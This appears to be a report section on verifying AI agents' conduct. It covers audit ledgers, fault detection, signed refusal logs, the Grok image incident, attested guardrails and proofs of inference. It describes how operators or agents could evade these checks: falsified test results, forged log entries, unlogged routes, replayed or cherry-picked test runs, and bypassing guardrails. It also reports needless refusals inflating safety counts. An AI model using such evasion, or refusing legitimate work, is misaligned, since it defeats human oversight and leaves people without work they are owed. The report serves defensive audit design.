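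They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger and asked it to write 100 false entries that would pass. All 65 entries with new wording failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same record and passed, because the check tested only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. In the accounts office, the equivalent would be copying last week's genuine "duplicate reported" line into this week's log. A stricter version allows each genuine sentence to support only one entry. After a small repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records in one format.

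### What the ledger cannot see

The proxy does not record the last tool output of a run, and the process that logs programs records only whether the program reported success, not what it printed. One of the two missed alterations was of this type. No second party confirms the prompts the harness writes either, so the check for invented entries skips them.

A harness can also send the model the same false result that it writes in its record, and the proxy then copies that false result accurately. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed tests to passes before the model saw them. Tests failed in 11 of its 14 runs. Checking the test program's exit code revealed the falsification in all 11, and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without falsification. This is a good reason to record what happens on the computer as well as what passes between the harness and the model.

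None of this works if the agent can go around the recorder. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the only way onto the network, and no other outside connection succeeded. A similar arrangement would close the accounts agent's browser gap, because every click that reached a supplier's website would have to pass a recorder. (The recorder would still have to be able to read encrypted traffic.)

A ledger of this type could also help explain why an action is missing, although Dai and colleagues tested it only on programming. If an unlisted supplier's invoice appears in a request to the model and no reply contains a payment order, the agent had received the invoice and no guardrail stopped an order. If a reply contains an order and the bank shows no payment, something blocked it. This gives the auditor partial evidence for claims 4 and 5, but she still can't tell whether the agent held the invoice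 because the supplier was unlisted or because it mistook the invoice for advertising.

### Proving that a message never came

Distributed-systems researchers, who study networks of computers that exchange messages, met the difficulty with omissions long before AI agents existed. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for computers whose owners don't trust each other. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of its messages. Every message carries the sender's signed commitment to the matching log entry, and the receiver has to return a signed acknowledgement. Other computers, called witnesses, collect these commitments, fetch the log and replay it on a reference copy of the software. If the replay's output differs from the log, the witnesses have proof of a fault.

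In the paper's toy example, each computer has ten units of storage to lend. If one has already lent five and then grants a request for eight, its own signed messages prove that it broke the rules, and the others "expose" it. If it ignores a request instead, no signed message proves that it did so, and the network may have lost or delayed the request. The others can therefore only "suspect" the computer, and their witnesses pass the request on to it again. The suspicion remains until the computer acknowledges the request.

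PeerReview therefore cannot expose a computer that ignores some messages but never sends a wrong one, as Haeberlen and colleagues admit. They tested a related strategy on a video stream in which viewers are supposed to pass data on to each other. One viewer did so only when its witnesses challenged it. It still received most of the stream, but it sent more traffic than if it had cooperated. An agent that reports duplicates only when somebody asks would be in a similar position. PeerReview would stop listing the agent as suspected once its late answer arrived, which is too lenient when lateness is itself the breach.

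Haeberlen and Kuznetsov generalize this in *The Fault Detection Problem*. A computer commits a commission fault when it sends messages that a correct one would not send, and those messages are enough to prove the fault. To prove an omission fault, observers would also need to know that some message was never sent, and there is "no self-contained proof" of that, since the message may still arrive.

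Some faults can't be traced to a particular computer. For example, two computers might each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and passes on the sum. If the sum is 23, at least one of the three is at fault, but the recipient can't tell which. Other faults can't be observed at all. The proof constructs one history with the fault and one without it, and the two look the same to every honest computer, like the two histories of March.

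Detecting omissions also takes more messages. If up to f computers may be faulty, the honest ones may need to send f + 2 messages for each original message to detect commission faults, and 3f + 4 to detect omissions. If at most one computer may be faulty, that is 3 messages for commission faults and 7 for omissions. The gap widens if all honest computers must also reach the same verdict. In a group of ten in which five may be faulty, the numbers are then 7 for commission faults and 81 for omissions.

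### A report owed by a deadline

These results assume that a message can take arbitrarily long. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that if communication and processing times have known limits, observers can establish an omission in finite time. The accounts agent's duty to report a duplicate within a day limits processing time, but the mail system has to limit delivery time. If it delivers every message within ten minutes, observers who have no report 24 hours and ten minutes after the duplicate arrived can establish the omission rather than only suspect it.

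To prove that the agent did not report a duplicate that came in at 9:00 on Tuesday, the company would need three records from outside the agent's control:

1. The log of incoming mail, with the duplicate in it.
2. A complete log of the address for reports up to 9:10 on Wednesday, with no report of that duplicate.
3. Evidence that the address was working, such as test messages that arrived every hour.

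Refuting a claim is therefore harder when the violation is an omission. One line on a bank statement disproves "the agent paid no unlisted supplier". To disprove "the agent reported every duplicate", the company needs a complete log of the reporting address, even if the agent missed only one. To support the claim that the agent reported every duplicate, the company would need to find every duplicate among the incoming invoices and match each one with a delivered report. The records would also have to run into April to include reports of duplicates from the last day of March.

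PeerReview's acknowledgements suggest a simpler arrangement. The company could require the agent to get a signed receipt from the mail server when it sends a report. An agent that has done its job then holds a receipt, whatever its own log contains. If no receipt comes back, the agent can try a second channel, such as the company's ticket system. If the address for reports is dead, that second attempt is evidence that the agent tried to report.

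Receipts also protect the agent from the person who receives its report. Without a receipt, the bookkeeper could read the report, pay the duplicate by mistake and later deny that anything arrived. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel call such disputes "he-said-she-said situations", in which two parties accuse each other of having failed.

PeerReview's replay step is harder to apply to agents built on language models, because it requires software that always produces the same output from the same input, and language models usually don't. A witness could treat the model's recorded reply as one more input and replay only the harness. That would show whether the harness correctly carried out an instruction to send a report, but not whether the model should have given such an instruction.

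### Who should keep the second record?

The accounts office has several candidates, and each has a different blind spot.

| Keeper | What it sees | What it misses | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or payment gateway | Everything sent through it | Other routes, such as a card used on a website | It usually belongs to the operator |
| Bank | Every payment from the accounts it holds | Who gave the order, and orders that never reached it | It may be partly liable for a fraudulent payment |
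| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what came back | What the harness then did, and calls to other models | It may be a defendant |
| Recipient of a payment or report | What arrived | Anything lost on the way or sent elsewhere | It may gain by denying receipt |

The model provider's copies of calls are useful because an operator that runs its own ledger could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. When they later tested two harnesses that stream replies, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those copies also matched, but there was no outside record to check the ledger against for the other 158 calls.

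Keeping a second record adds fairly little overhead. The ledger has to hold only slightly more data than the record it checks, although the version that Dai and colleagues built stored almost three times as much. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. PeerReview added more overhead because its computers also had to check each other. When each computer had five witnesses, average traffic in an e-mail system rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

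Privacy is a bigger problem, since a full copy of the model's traffic contains everything the agent read, including bank details and staff emails. *Auditable Claims* recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting who can see them and for how long. The gateway in the March case stores each attachment's hash, so an auditor doesn't have to read a file to confirm that the one sent was the one approved. The payee, amount and date would be enough to check the ban on unlisted suppliers. But an auditor who wants to know why the agent held an invoice needs the text, so a company that keeps only these fields loses most of its evidence for claim 5.

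Outside parties may also refuse to share their records. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel note in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that organisations with conflicting interests, such as business competitors, may be reluctant to share information. A supplier, for example, has little reason to show its records to a customer's auditor.

A record keeper can also be an accomplice. In another of the storage examples in *PeerReview*, one computer borrows a second time without returning what it already has. The lender detects this but does not report it, and the other computers see only a normal loan. PeerReview guarantees detection only if each computer, or at least one of its witnesses, is honest. An unlisted supplier that the accounts agent has just paid is therefore a poor witness, and the bank is a better one. Two departments that report to the same finance director are not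 much better than one. The company's ledger and the model provider's copies are a stronger pair, because the company and the provider would probably be on opposite sides of a dispute over the missed duplicate.

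## What does a signed record of a refusal prove?

When the accounts agent holds an invoice, the bank has nothing to record. The only trace of the decision is whatever the agent's own side writes down, such as a refusal record, which is a signed entry stating that a system declined a request or an action. Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose formats for these records. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has endorsed neither draft, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it.

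### Matching every request to an outcome

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) covers systems that generate text, images or other content on request. When a request arrives, the system signs an entry called ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. It must then sign exactly one outcome that refers back to that entry: GENERATE if it produced the content, DENY if it refused, or ERROR if an error occurred.

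The system sends each entry to a transparency service, an outside log that returns a receipt proving the entry is included. (SCITT is the IETF's architecture for such services.) A system that logged requests only after its safety check could leave out the ones it handled badly. If the service already has the ATTEMPT entry, a missing outcome will be visible.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests in a day, fulfils 940, refuses 55 and fails on 5. The log should then satisfy:

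attempts = generated + denied + errors

1,000 = 940 + 55 + 5

An auditor can detect several faults this way:

| What the system did | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Left out the outcomes of 10 requests | 1,000 attempts and 990 outcomes |
| Added a DENY for a request that never arrived | 1,000 attempts and 1,001 outcomes |
| Gave one request two outcomes and another none | Equal totals, but two requests without a proper match |

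Because of the last fault, she has to match the entries one by one as well as compare the totals. A missing outcome does not always mean misconduct, since the request may still be waiting for a human reviewer.

### Requests that leave no gap

Suppose 40 of the 940 images were ones the system should have refused, and the log's keeper removes those 40 ATTEMPT entries together with their outcomes. The equation still holds:

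960 = 900 + 55 + 5

The share of refused requests even rises, from 5.5% to 5.7%. Kamimura points out this weakness and says detecting the removal requires a commitment to the whole set of entries, such as the transparency service's own log. That protects only entries that have reached the service. Entries take up to a day to get there in the most basic deployment the draft describes, and seconds in the strictest.

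The keeper could also have the system sign DENY for those 40 images. The log would then show 1,000 = 900 + 95 + 5, and every signature would be valid. In Kamimura's words, a record establishes "that a refusal was claimed and when", not that the refusal was correct. It also doesn't establish that the refusal took place, because a system can deliver an image and sign a DENY for it.

A request that the system never logs is even harder to find. If another 200 requests arrive through an interface without logging, the service has handled 1,200, but the log shows 1,000 and still balances. Kamimura accepts that the design can't detect this. Attested hardware might help, but according to the draft, it would not by itself show that the log contains every request.

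Outsiders could partly check whether the log is complete by sending requests of their own. Each ATTEMPT contains a hash of the prompt, so a tester can hash the prompt she sent and look for the result in the log. If it isn't there, the log is incomplete. But a provider that recognises testers could log their requests and skip other people's.

The proposal has barely been put into practice. Kamimura knows of no external implementation. The VeritasChain Standards Organization, to which Kamimura belongs, has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's record format. No regulatory, judicial or audit proceeding has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

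The format also suits an image generator better than an accounts agent. An invoice from an unlisted supplier arrives in the agent's queue without anyone asking the agent to pay it. The operator would have to treat every incoming invoice as a request. Otherwise, the agent could hold an invoice without a matching ATTEMPT.

### The Grok incident

Kamimura justifies the proposal with a January 2026 incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to the draft, Grok generated millions of harmful images while xAI claimed that moderation was working, and outsiders had no way to check whether Grok refused anything. The claim about the images holds up well, but the claims about xAI's assurances and outsiders' inability to check are too strong.

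In late December, users of the social network X began asking Grok's public account there to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, but it also counted men and children, and its definition included people in swimwear. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and estimated from this that there were more than 23,000 overall.

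The provider's statements were less consistent than the draft implies. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that one of X's annual risk reports to the European Union described the controls on child sexual abuse material as "managed". TechSpot reported that a spokesperson told the press during the incident that X removes illegal content and suspends accounts. That describes what X does after an image appears, not what Grok refuses to make. Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January Grok's account had posted "We've identified lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's post is a doubtful source for a company's position.

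Outsiders could also check some of Grok's behaviour. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed 50,000 user requests and 20,000 images. Others could examine Grok's responses to particular prompts. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports Reuters' finding that Grok still sexualised people when users said the subjects had not consented.

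Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, can demand records and fine companies that don't answer its information requests accurately and completely. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page updated on 14 October, Ofcom reports that it has used its formal powers to gather extensive information. Nine months after opening the case, it had made no finding on illegal content.

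Kamimura's complaint is fairer when applied to refusals. If a public request gets no image, outsiders can't tell whether the model refused, a filter intervened or the system ignored the message. They can see even less of Grok's app and website, where people generate images in private.

A refusal log probably would not have revealed the problem sooner. Each of the 4.4 million images would have had a GENERATE entry, and the equation would have balanced. An auditor could not have identified the harmful images from the hashes in the log, whereas anyone could see the images on X. The log would have been more useful for testing a specific claim by X about how many requests Grok had refused.

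### A signed record of staged attacks

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes recording deliberate attacks instead of everyday requests. The target is an "agent-governance system" (in this report's terms, a guardrail), which decides which changes agents may make and records the permitted ones in a ledger. The system's operator runs a published set of probes, each attacking a newly built, isolated copy of the system. In the accounts office, one probe might order a payment to an unlisted supplier.

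The operator then signs a document called a Refusal Digest. For each probe it gives the attack, the exact error message with which the system refused, the types of event that a successful attack would have added to the ledger, and the complete ledger of the attempt. For the unlisted supplier, the forbidden event might be "payment sent". Anyone with the operator's public key can then check the digest offline in six steps:

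1. The required fields are present, including an error message for each refusal.
2. The document matches its hash, and the operator's signature is valid.
3. Each ledger event matches its own hash, and any signature on it is valid.
4. No refused attack has a forbidden event in its ledger.
5. The stated numbers of attacks and refusals match the probes listed.
6. The identifiers and the order of steps follow from a value called the run's seed.

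A digest can pass all six even when an attack succeeded, because the format has an outcome called "unexpected pass" for that case. If the system refused 19 of 20 attacks and the operator recorded the failure honestly, the digest is valid. To find out whether every attack failed, a reader must also check whether the two totals in step 5 are equal.

The seed is there to prevent replay. Without it, an operator could run the probes once and publish the same ledgers every week. Under Sabey's rules, each run has its own 32-byte seed, which determines details such as the invoice number in the test. A ledger from last week contains last week's invoice number, so it fails step 6 under this week's seed. A reader can do this step only for probes whose rules her software knows. The attacks stay the same so that everyone knows what the system faced. Sabey also recommends computing each seed from the previous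 digest's hash, which makes later changes to the series detectable.

An operator that holds the keys for signing ledger events could also cheat without replay. It could work out this week's invoice number and write a matching ledger, and it wouldn't need to attack anything.

An operator could also run the test several times and publish the best result. Sabey argues that an operator gains nothing by choosing a convenient seed, because the system should refuse under every seed. That argument is convincing for a fixed rule, such as a list of permitted payees, but less convincing when a language model makes the decision. Suppose a model refuses each of ten attacks with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it refuses all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the operator runs the test five times, the chance that the model refuses all ten attacks in at least one run is 1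 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. Computing the seed from the last digest doesn't prevent this, because the operator can repeat the run with the same seed. An outside party could make repeated runs harder by issuing the seed and expecting the digest within minutes.

Sabey states three further limits:

- The operator vouches for its own run. A later version may add signatures from independent testers.
- Nothing ties the digest to the build that customers use, so the operator could test a stricter one.
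- A digest covers only the attacks it contains and only the time of the run. With weekly tests, someone could switch the guardrail off on Tuesday and back on before the next run.

### Was it the model or the guardrail?

Suppose the accounts agent's log contains a DENY for a payment to an unlisted supplier. The model may have checked the list and not ordered the payment, a guardrail may have blocked a payment the model ordered, or a filter may have rejected the invoice before the model saw it.

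A refusal could show restraint only if the model itself decided to refuse. If the agent tried to place an order and an external control blocked it, the record counts against the agent. If a filter removed an invoice before the model saw it, the record isn't evidence about the agent either way.

Kamimura defines a refusal as a decision by "an AI system", and the format has no standard field for recording which part of the system made it. An operator could add one, because the format allows extra fields. An auditor could then check that field against the provider's copy of the model's reply, which shows whether the model ordered the payment. In Sabey's tests, it is clear which part refused, because the probe makes the forbidden order and the guardrail stops it.

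Among the six claims about an action not taken, the two kinds of record reach these:

| Claim | Log of attempts and outcomes | Digest of staged attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No harm was seen | Does not cover harm | Does not cover harm |
| 2. No record shows the action | Yes, for a request whose only outcome is DENY | Yes, for the ledger of each refused attack |
| 3. The action did not happen | No, because the system may have acted without logging it | Only within the test, if the operator is honest and the ledger covers every route |
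| 4. The agent had the opportunity | Partly: the request arrived, but the system may have been unable to fulfil it | Partly: the test supplied the occasion, but the guardrail may have made the action impossible |
| 5. The agent itself declined | Only with reliable evidence of what the model did and why | No, the guardrail refused |
| 6. It would decline again | No | Some evidence about the guardrail, for the same attacks |

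A control would strengthen the digest. After the attack with the unlisted supplier, the tester could send the same invoice from a listed one. If that payment goes through, the system was able to pay and the list caused the earlier refusal. Without this control, a broken payment tool could earn a perfect score. The ledger shows the steps that set up each attack, which is some evidence that the system was running, but not that it could have paid.

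### Refused once, done anyway

A refusal record can be true even if the action went ahead later. Suppose the accounts agent refuses to pay an unlisted supplier at 10:00. At 10:05 the bookkeeper asks it to "settle the outstanding balance", and it pays. The log has two attempts, one DENY and one GENERATE, so it balances. The new wording gives the second request a different hash, so the two requests look unrelated unless the system fills in the optional session identifier. If the agent pays through its unlogged browser tool instead, the log may contain only the refusal.

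Grok's restrictions left this kind of gap. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the following week it said that nobody could prompt the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, so someone refused by the public account could try again there in private.

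A log that covered only the X account would have recorded the refusal but missed the second attempt. Vergnolle found a similar problem with scope in X's three annual risk reports, none of which assessed any of Grok's three variants. A provider that chooses which services to log could leave out the ones with the worst record.

The company can identify a refused payment by what it would have done, so the refusal record would contain the invoice number, payee and amount. The auditor would look for a matching payment on every bank and card statement up to the date the supplier cancelled the invoice. A match doesn't always count against the agent. The supplier may have joined the approved list in the meantime, or the bookkeeper may have paid by hand, in which case the agent still refrained.

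### Logging rejected plans

International guidance from July 2026 advises agent developers to log reasoning traces as well as inputs, tool calls and results. The traces should show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

Such a trace bears more directly on claim 5, that the agent itself declined, than either type of refusal record does. Suppose it reads "Could pay €2,300 now. Supplier not on list. Hold." The agent had evidently noticed the invoice and considered paying it, and its stated reason for holding was the fact that made the payment forbidden. If it had mistaken the invoice for advertising, the trace would probably look different.

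A reasoning trace is text generated by the model, and the stated reason may not be what led to the decision. If developers reward agents for writing down forbidden plans and rejecting them, agents will probably write more such entries, including some for plans they were never going to carry out. Agents also reject plans for ordinary reasons, such as deciding against paying by card because a bank transfer is cheaper, so an auditor can't treat every rejected plan as restraint.

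This advice conflicts with Kamimura's privacy rules, which forbid storing the prompt because the log could become a collection of harmful material. Invoices are less dangerous, but they are still confidential. The company could keep the full trace under restricted access and put only its hash in the shared log, so that an auditor could check the trace against the hash in a dispute.

### When refusals become a score

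If customers or regulators treat a large number of refusals as proof of safety, providers have a reason to refuse more. The 55 DENY entries in the earlier example could be 55 forbidden requests, or 5 forbidden requests and 50 harmless ones, and the equation would be the same. A provider could also have its own accounts send 500 obviously forbidden prompts. The log would then show 1,500 = 940 + 555 + 5, about ten times as many refusals, with no change in how the system treats its customers.

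Recent studies give some reason to expect needless refusals in these counts. Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested in 2025 leaned towards answering "no", and when Dai and colleagues tested SWE-agent in 2026, it rejected about 9% of tool calls during ordinary programming tasks. Under Kamimura's definitions, these rejections look more like errors than refusals, but the system assigns the label, and a DENY looks better on the record than an error. Neither study measured how often agents turn down legitimate work, so the size of the distortion is uncertain.

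Sabey's digest creates a similar incentive, because a guardrail that blocks every payment would refuse every attack. Testing permitted actions too would expose this flaw. Suppose a test has 50 invoices from unlisted suppliers and 50 from listed ones. System A refuses all 100, while System B refuses 48 of the unlisted invoices and 2 of the listed ones. A refuses twice as many invoices as B and stops every attack, but it would leave every legitimate bill unpaid. Whether B is good enough depends on how much its two forbidden payments would cost.

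A signed refusal is stronger evidence when the system had a duty to act. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the agent to report a duplicate invoice, and the log contains a signed DENY for that request. A company might falsely claim that its agent refused a forbidden payment, but it has little reason to invent a refusal to send a required report. The record shows that the request arrived and that the company's own system recorded a refusal. To prove the omission, the claimant must still show that no report reached its address by another route before the deadline.

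## Can attested hardware or a proof of computation show that an agent stayed within its limits?

A valid signature on a refusal record shows whose key signed it, but not which program was running at the time. The company could publish the code of a strict guardrail but run a lax one. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement about which program it loaded and ran.

### How remote attestation works

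The technique relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, so that even an administrator can't read or change what runs inside. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure. For the accounts agent's guardrail, it would go as follows:

1. The company publishes the guardrail's source code and loads the program into the isolated environment.
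2. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The program takes an input, such as a request to the agent, and produces an output.
4. The program asks the hardware for an attestation document. This contains the measurement and a hash of the input and output, and the hardware signs it with a key that the company can't reach.
5. The auditor checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider. She computes the measurement herself from the public source code and compares it with the one in the document, then does the same with the hash of the input and output.

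A change to the guardrail's code or to the output would show up in one of these comparisons.

The auditor no longer has to trust the company about which program ran, but she does have to trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says this means trusting the vendor's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from signals such as timing or power use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chips excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the protection they offer. This exclusion matters most when the company under audit keeps the machine in its own server room.

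### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues tried attestation with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and can chat with people on platforms such as Telegram. The agent used GPT-5.1 as its model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as its isolated environment. The researchers put the guardrail inside a wrapper program that every model input, tool call and output had to pass through. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer's agent loads, so the agent's prompts stay private.

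They then simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. The verifier's checks caught all 210 changes.

Guardrails and responses were 25% to 38% slower inside the isolated environment. Jin and colleagues report an average of 34%, although the plain mean of their four comparisons is about 30%. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost only about $140 a month ($0.192 an hour), but that was 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server, mainly because the whole guardrail and its operating system had to fit in memory.

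The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails, including Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples in a standard collection of chat messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. They warn that proof of a guardrail should not yet be "interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". Because the guardrail has to be open source, a dishonest developer can also try different wordings on it until one gets past.

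The attestation also has gaps. The hardware doesn't measure the agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the isolated environment might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, which can't execute anything. The wrapper also reached Llama Guard through an outside service, so the attestation shows that the wrapper sent the text there, but not which model classified it. In the chat version, the document covers the response but not the question, so an accounts agent's attested "Nothing to report" could be the answer to a question about a different month.

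### Proving which model produced a reply

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a model to get an output) doesn't require trust in any hardware. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It then writes the whole computation as equations and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing those values or the weights.

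In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the statement to be proved consists of the weight commitment, the prompt, the reply, a random number from the client, and a policy that sets the degree of randomness, the maximum length and the stopping rule. The proof shows that the committed model, given this prompt and policy, produces exactly this reply and stops where the policy requires.

Most of the equations involve sums, because multiplying matrices means adding up products. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a huge sum without computing it. An example is the sum of g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the sum is 11. The prover sends the partial sum as a function of x alone, which is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that this function's values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.

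A prover who falsely claims 12 has to send a different line, such as 6x + 3. The verifier then picks a random x, such as 10. The false line gives 63 there instead of the correct 53, so the prover now has to defend another false value. Two different lines meet at most once, and the verifier picks x from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so a false claim almost certainly stays false. After another round with a random y, the verifier only has to check a single value of g, which she can do directly.

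Costs have fallen quickly. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Models ordinarily make one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) that they write, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens this way. Newer systems can prove a whole reply at once. Anthropic released one of them, FlashProve, in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its figures:

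| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens per second |
| Compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times as long | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
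| Time to check it | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If the accounts agent handled 500 invoices a month, with one request of that size for each, proving every request would cost $32 a month.

For a small office, price is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding a provider that serves a version of the model whose computation can be proved. Both systems use an integer version, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Sable's version has the same top-ranked next token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the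 integer version to its customers, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* says neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve.

FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens of context (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026), which leaves little room for a supplier's correspondence. Sable handles 16,384, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Someone who collected about 19,000 of them could reconstruct a model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

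### What a proof of one reply leaves open

Suppose the company shows the auditor a valid Sable proof that its model answered "Hold, supplier not on list" to an invoice of 12 March. She can conclude that the committed model gives this reply to this prompt, and that the reply contains no payment order. The second conclusion depends on the stopping rule, without which the company could cut the reply off before a payment order, or before a sentence reporting a duplicate, and still have a valid proof. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts replies shortened in this way.

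But the company chose which reply to show her. It may have sent the model the same invoice again an hour later and received a payment order, and it doesn't have to provide a proof of that reply to anyone. Each proof covers only its own prompt and reply, so the company could provide a thousand proofs of harmless replies and still have withheld a harmful one.

The proven reply may also not be the one the agent acted on. Song describes such a proof as showing that the provider possesses a valid computation, not "which GPU executed what". If the agent paid the supplier in March on the instructions of a cheaper model, the company could run the approved model in April and prove that its output was "Hold". To rule this out, the company would have to send a hash of each reply to an outside party before the agent acted on it.

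Song's own design avoids the integer version by checking a random sample of the computation that the provider's ordinary software performed. At its default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth makes proving about 6.6 times as much work, but the provider could still replace 30 tokens in a reply of 500, or 6%, which might be enough for a payment order.

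Most of these proofs also cover only the model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove a single run of the model and leave out the tools that the provider hosts. The provider could fabricate those tools' results. For example, an agent might withhold payment on an invoice only because the provider falsified a search of the approved list so that it returned nothing.

Proofs are more useful for finding out why the model held the invoice. The auditor could ask for a second proof with the same weights and prompt, except that the supplier is on the list. If the model now orders the payment, it held the invoice because the supplier wasn't on the list, which is the test for having declined. Decoding must be deterministic, or the two replies could differ by chance. Proofs could also link test results to the live service, which Sabey's signed digests of refused attacks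 can't do. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods.

### A key that only the gate holds

To rule out payments that nobody showed the auditor, the company can involve the bank. Suppose the bank accepts only orders signed with one secret key, and only an attested program, the gate, holds that key. The set-up would be:

1. The gate starts in an isolated environment and generates a pair of keys there, one secret and one public.
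2. It puts the public key into an attestation document. The auditor checks the document and reads the gate's source code.
3. The company registers the public key with the bank and cancels every other way of paying.
4. When the agent sends an order, the gate looks up the payee's account number on the approved list and signs the order only if it finds it.

The bank pays only orders with a valid signature, only the gate can produce that signature, and the gate signs only if the payee is on the list. So no payment to an unlisted supplier went through, which is claim 3 of the six. The auditor doesn't have to search for anything to establish this, whereas an ordinary payment gateway would need a complete log to support the same conclusion. Checking an account number against a list is also exact, unlike Llama Guard's classification of what is unsafe.

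Each step depends on conditions that can fail:

| What must hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The bank rejects every order without the gate's signature | A company card or a direct debit still works |
| Nobody else has the key | Someone made a backup, or the bank still accepts an old key |
| The program applies the rule correctly | It compares names, and an unlisted supplier uses a listed name |
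| The list is right | The agent can edit it, or someone adds a supplier for five minutes |
| Each signature works once | The bank pays the same signed order twice |
| The auditor checks every version | An update changes the measurement and nobody reads the new code |
| The isolation holds | Someone with physical access extracts the key |

The condition on the key is awkward in practice because a broken server stops all payments if no backup exists. One solution is a key server that releases the key to any machine with the right measurement, so a replacement can take over. noze describes a design of this type that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025, calling it "just a sketch of our research". The auditor has to check the key server too, since whoever controls it could release the key to another program.

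The gate can't make an agent report a duplicate, because the agent doesn't need a signature to stay silent. It could still prevent the resulting loss. If the gate doesn't sign a second payment for what looks like the same invoice until it has a receipt for a report, nobody can pay the €8,000 duplicate unnoticed. The bookkeeper, who paid it by hand, would have had to go through the gate as well.

### A second copy without a gate

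The gate works because the company can't get around its bank. Many forbidden actions have no such gate. Any mail server can send an e-mail, and an agent can search for security flaws from any computer with a network connection. If the company runs a second copy of the agent without the guardrail, the first machine's attestations stay valid because they describe only that machine. A proof of inference likewise can't show that the same weights aren't running elsewhere.

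Researchers working on international AI agreements have proposed accounting for everything that a set of machines computes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would let a verifier confirm that none of its workloads contributed to such a model, and that together they use up the full capacity of its data centres. The room left for undeclared work is:

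undeclared work ≤ total capacity − verified work

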